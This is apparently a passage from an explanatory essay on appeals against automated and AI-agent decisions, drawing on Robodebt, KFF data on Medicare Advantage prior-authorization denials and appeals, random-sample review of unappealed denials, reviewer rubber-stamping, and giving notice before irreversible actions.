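From early in the Robodebt scheme, members of an administrative tribunal ruled in individual appeals that averaging could not prove a debt. The government generally accepted those rulings without appealing, so the cases did not reach the level at which the tribunal published its decisions. The rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the government kept using the same calculation to raise debts against others until a Federal Court case in November 2019. If a successful appeal creates no duty to correct similar cases, a faulty system can stay in operation indefinitely.

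Operators of AI agents can directly apply the lessons about notice, burden of proof and similar cases, but not the error rates, which depended on those particular rules and records. Agents' errors may also be harder to correct. Averaging was wrong in the same way every time, so one successful appeal revealed the fault in all the other cases. An agent may misread one person's letter and another's payroll record, so staff would have no single rule to search for and would need good logs to find similar cases.

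### How many people appeal

The most detailed current figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage. Medicare is the US public insurance for older people, and about half of the Americans on it choose a private Medicare Advantage plan instead of the government's own. These plans often require prior authorization, which means the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. Insurers use both staff and software, sometimes including AI, to make these decisions. The figures do not separate them, so they do not measure how well AI performs.

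*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials. Insurers therefore reversed about 380,000 denials at least in part, while more than 3.6 million were never appealed.

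In 2025, the largest insurers, which have 69% of enrolment, denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The fall from 80.7% does not show that first decisions improved, because the two analyses cover different insurers and requests and calculate the averages differently. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals in 2025, so the number of unchallenged denials cannot be calculated from these data.

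Insurers differ greatly in how often they reverse denials on appeal. In 2024 Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials, while Kaiser reversed 51.0%. A high rate may mean that an insurer makes many bad first decisions, that doctors often leave out a document and supply it on appeal, or that the insurer reviews appeals generously. KFF mentions the missing paperwork as a possible explanation and adds that patients may wait longer for care either way.

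### The 900 cases nobody looked at

Suppose an agency's agent denies 1,000 claims. People appeal 100 of the denials, and reviewers overturn 80. The agency has corrected 80 cases, but the agent's overall error rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the other 900 denials were wrong. The rate is not necessarily 80% (the share of appealed denials that reviewers overturned) or 8% (the share of all denials that they overturned).

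If the reviewers were right about all 100 appeals, the number of wrong denials could be anything from 80 to 980. The table shows how much the appeals achieved under four possible error rates among the 900 denials that nobody appealed.

| Share of the 900 that are wrong | Wrong denials in total | Share that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 100% |
| 5% | 125 | 64% |
| 20% | 260 | 31% |
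| 80% | 800 | 10% |

The 900 probably contain a smaller share of errors than the 100, because people who know they do not qualify seldom appeal, while those with strong evidence often do. But people also fail to appeal because they are ill, cannot read the letter or never received it, whether or not the denial was correct. Appeals can therefore miss many errors, as in the MiDAS review, where the state found most of them by rereading old cases.

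Officials who look for problems only where many people appeal can miss services where appeals often succeed, as figures from traditional Medicare show. KFF found that in 2022 people appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. For certain medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5% of denials but won 63.9% of those appeals.

The agency can estimate how many of the 900 cases are wrong by reviewing a random sample as if the people had appealed. If reviewers examine 100 and find 20 wrong, they can correct those 20 and estimate that between 13% and 29% of the 900 are wrong, or roughly 120 to 260 cases. If they find none, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3%, by the same calculation that applies to clean cases in a staged rollout. Reviewing 100 cases at 30 minutes each takes 50 hours.

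Random review also takes little work for very large systems, because its precision depends mainly on the sample size, not on the number of denials. Reviewing a random sample of 1,000 of Medicare Advantage's 3.6 million unappealed denials would estimate their error rate to within about three percentage points. This review would correct few cases directly, but a high error rate would justify a wider search.

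### When people cannot use an appeal

People often have to appeal when they are least able to. Someone who has just lost a benefit may have to find old payslips, understand a legal letter and meet a deadline while looking for money for food. They may also have to appeal more than once. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) cites a nursing-home executive who had to help residents appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, "winning every time". A resident without such help might have gone home after the first denial.

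When appeals repeatedly succeed, it is a sign that the first decisions are faulty. Two government reports from 2026 concern denials of rehabilitation and other care after a hospital stay. Henry, in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, writes that in some cases insurers overturned 95% of the denials that people appealed. An operator that sees a figure like this should stop the agent from issuing that kind of denial until someone has found the cause, because it would be unreasonable to make each patient prove the same point again.

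The operator can also do much of the work of an appeal. It can accept objections by phone or by one-word text reply, and collect the evidence itself. Dana should not have to prove that she has no job when an official can call the supermarket. A neighbour, doctor or charity should be able to object for someone who is ill. People may soon use their own AI agents to write appeals. This would help those who struggle with forms, but it would favour people who have such agents.

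If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and the plans sold on the Affordable Care Act's federal marketplace have no such step. In 2025 the large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in marketplace plans. According to KFF, the health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers look more carefully at the first appeal. The three groups of patients and plans differ in many other ways, so the figures suggest this effect but don't prove it.

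### Reviewers who agree with the machine

A human reviewer who simply trusts the agent is of little use. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most dangerous commands, and MiDAS's findings were often wrong even when staff had taken part. Reviewers may do better on appeals, because they have an objection to consider as well as the agent's conclusion. But an official with 60 appeals to finish in a day can still save time by agreeing with the agent.

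The agency could hide the AI agent's conclusion until the reviewer has read the evidence and recorded a view. It could also test reviewers by adding old cases to the queue that are known to have been wrongly decided, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a disputed case. If reviewers overturn only eight of 20 such cases, they are missing more than half of these errors, and the agency has a reason to distrust the denials they uphold.

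An official reviewing an appeal may hesitate to record that the agent was wrong if their manager has promised savings from it. An outside reviewer has less reason to hesitate but may know less about the benefit. Sending a random share of upheld appeals to an outside reviewer would combine some advantages of both.

### Fraudulent appeals and permanent harm

If payments continue during a review, someone who is not entitled to a benefit can appeal just to receive it for longer. In Dana's agency, two extra weeks of payments are worth $560. Software can also produce thousands of false appeals cheaply. The agency can limit the loss by continuing payments only for people whose identity it has already checked, doing so only once for each decision, and recovering the money from people who lose their appeals.

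Suspending the effect is not always the safer choice. Suppose a bank's agent blocks a $9,000 transfer to an unfamiliar account, and someone claiming to be the customer objects. If the bank releases the money during the review and the objector is a thief, the money is gone. If it holds the money for three hours while an employee calls the customer on a known number, an honest customer suffers only a delay. The operator should therefore keep whichever state it can most easily change later, which means paying Dana but holding the bank transfer. When waiting would cause serious harm, for example because the transfer pays for urgent surgery, the review has to be faster.

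Some harm has already happened before anyone can object. If the gym discovered the cancellation after the class, it could offer the customer a free class but could not give back the one they missed. Australia refunded people who had paid false debts, but the refunds did not give them back the years they had lived with the demands.

This is a strong reason not to treat an appeal path as permission for riskier actions. People should have the chance to object before an agent does anything permanent to them. The housing agency could have told Dana on 2 March that it would stop her payment on 16 March unless she replied. It would then have learned that the wages were false before she missed any rent, and if she had ignored the letter, she would have been no worse off than with an immediate stop. Where the agency can't give notice, because the action is urgent or a warning would help a criminal,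 a person should approve the action before it runs.
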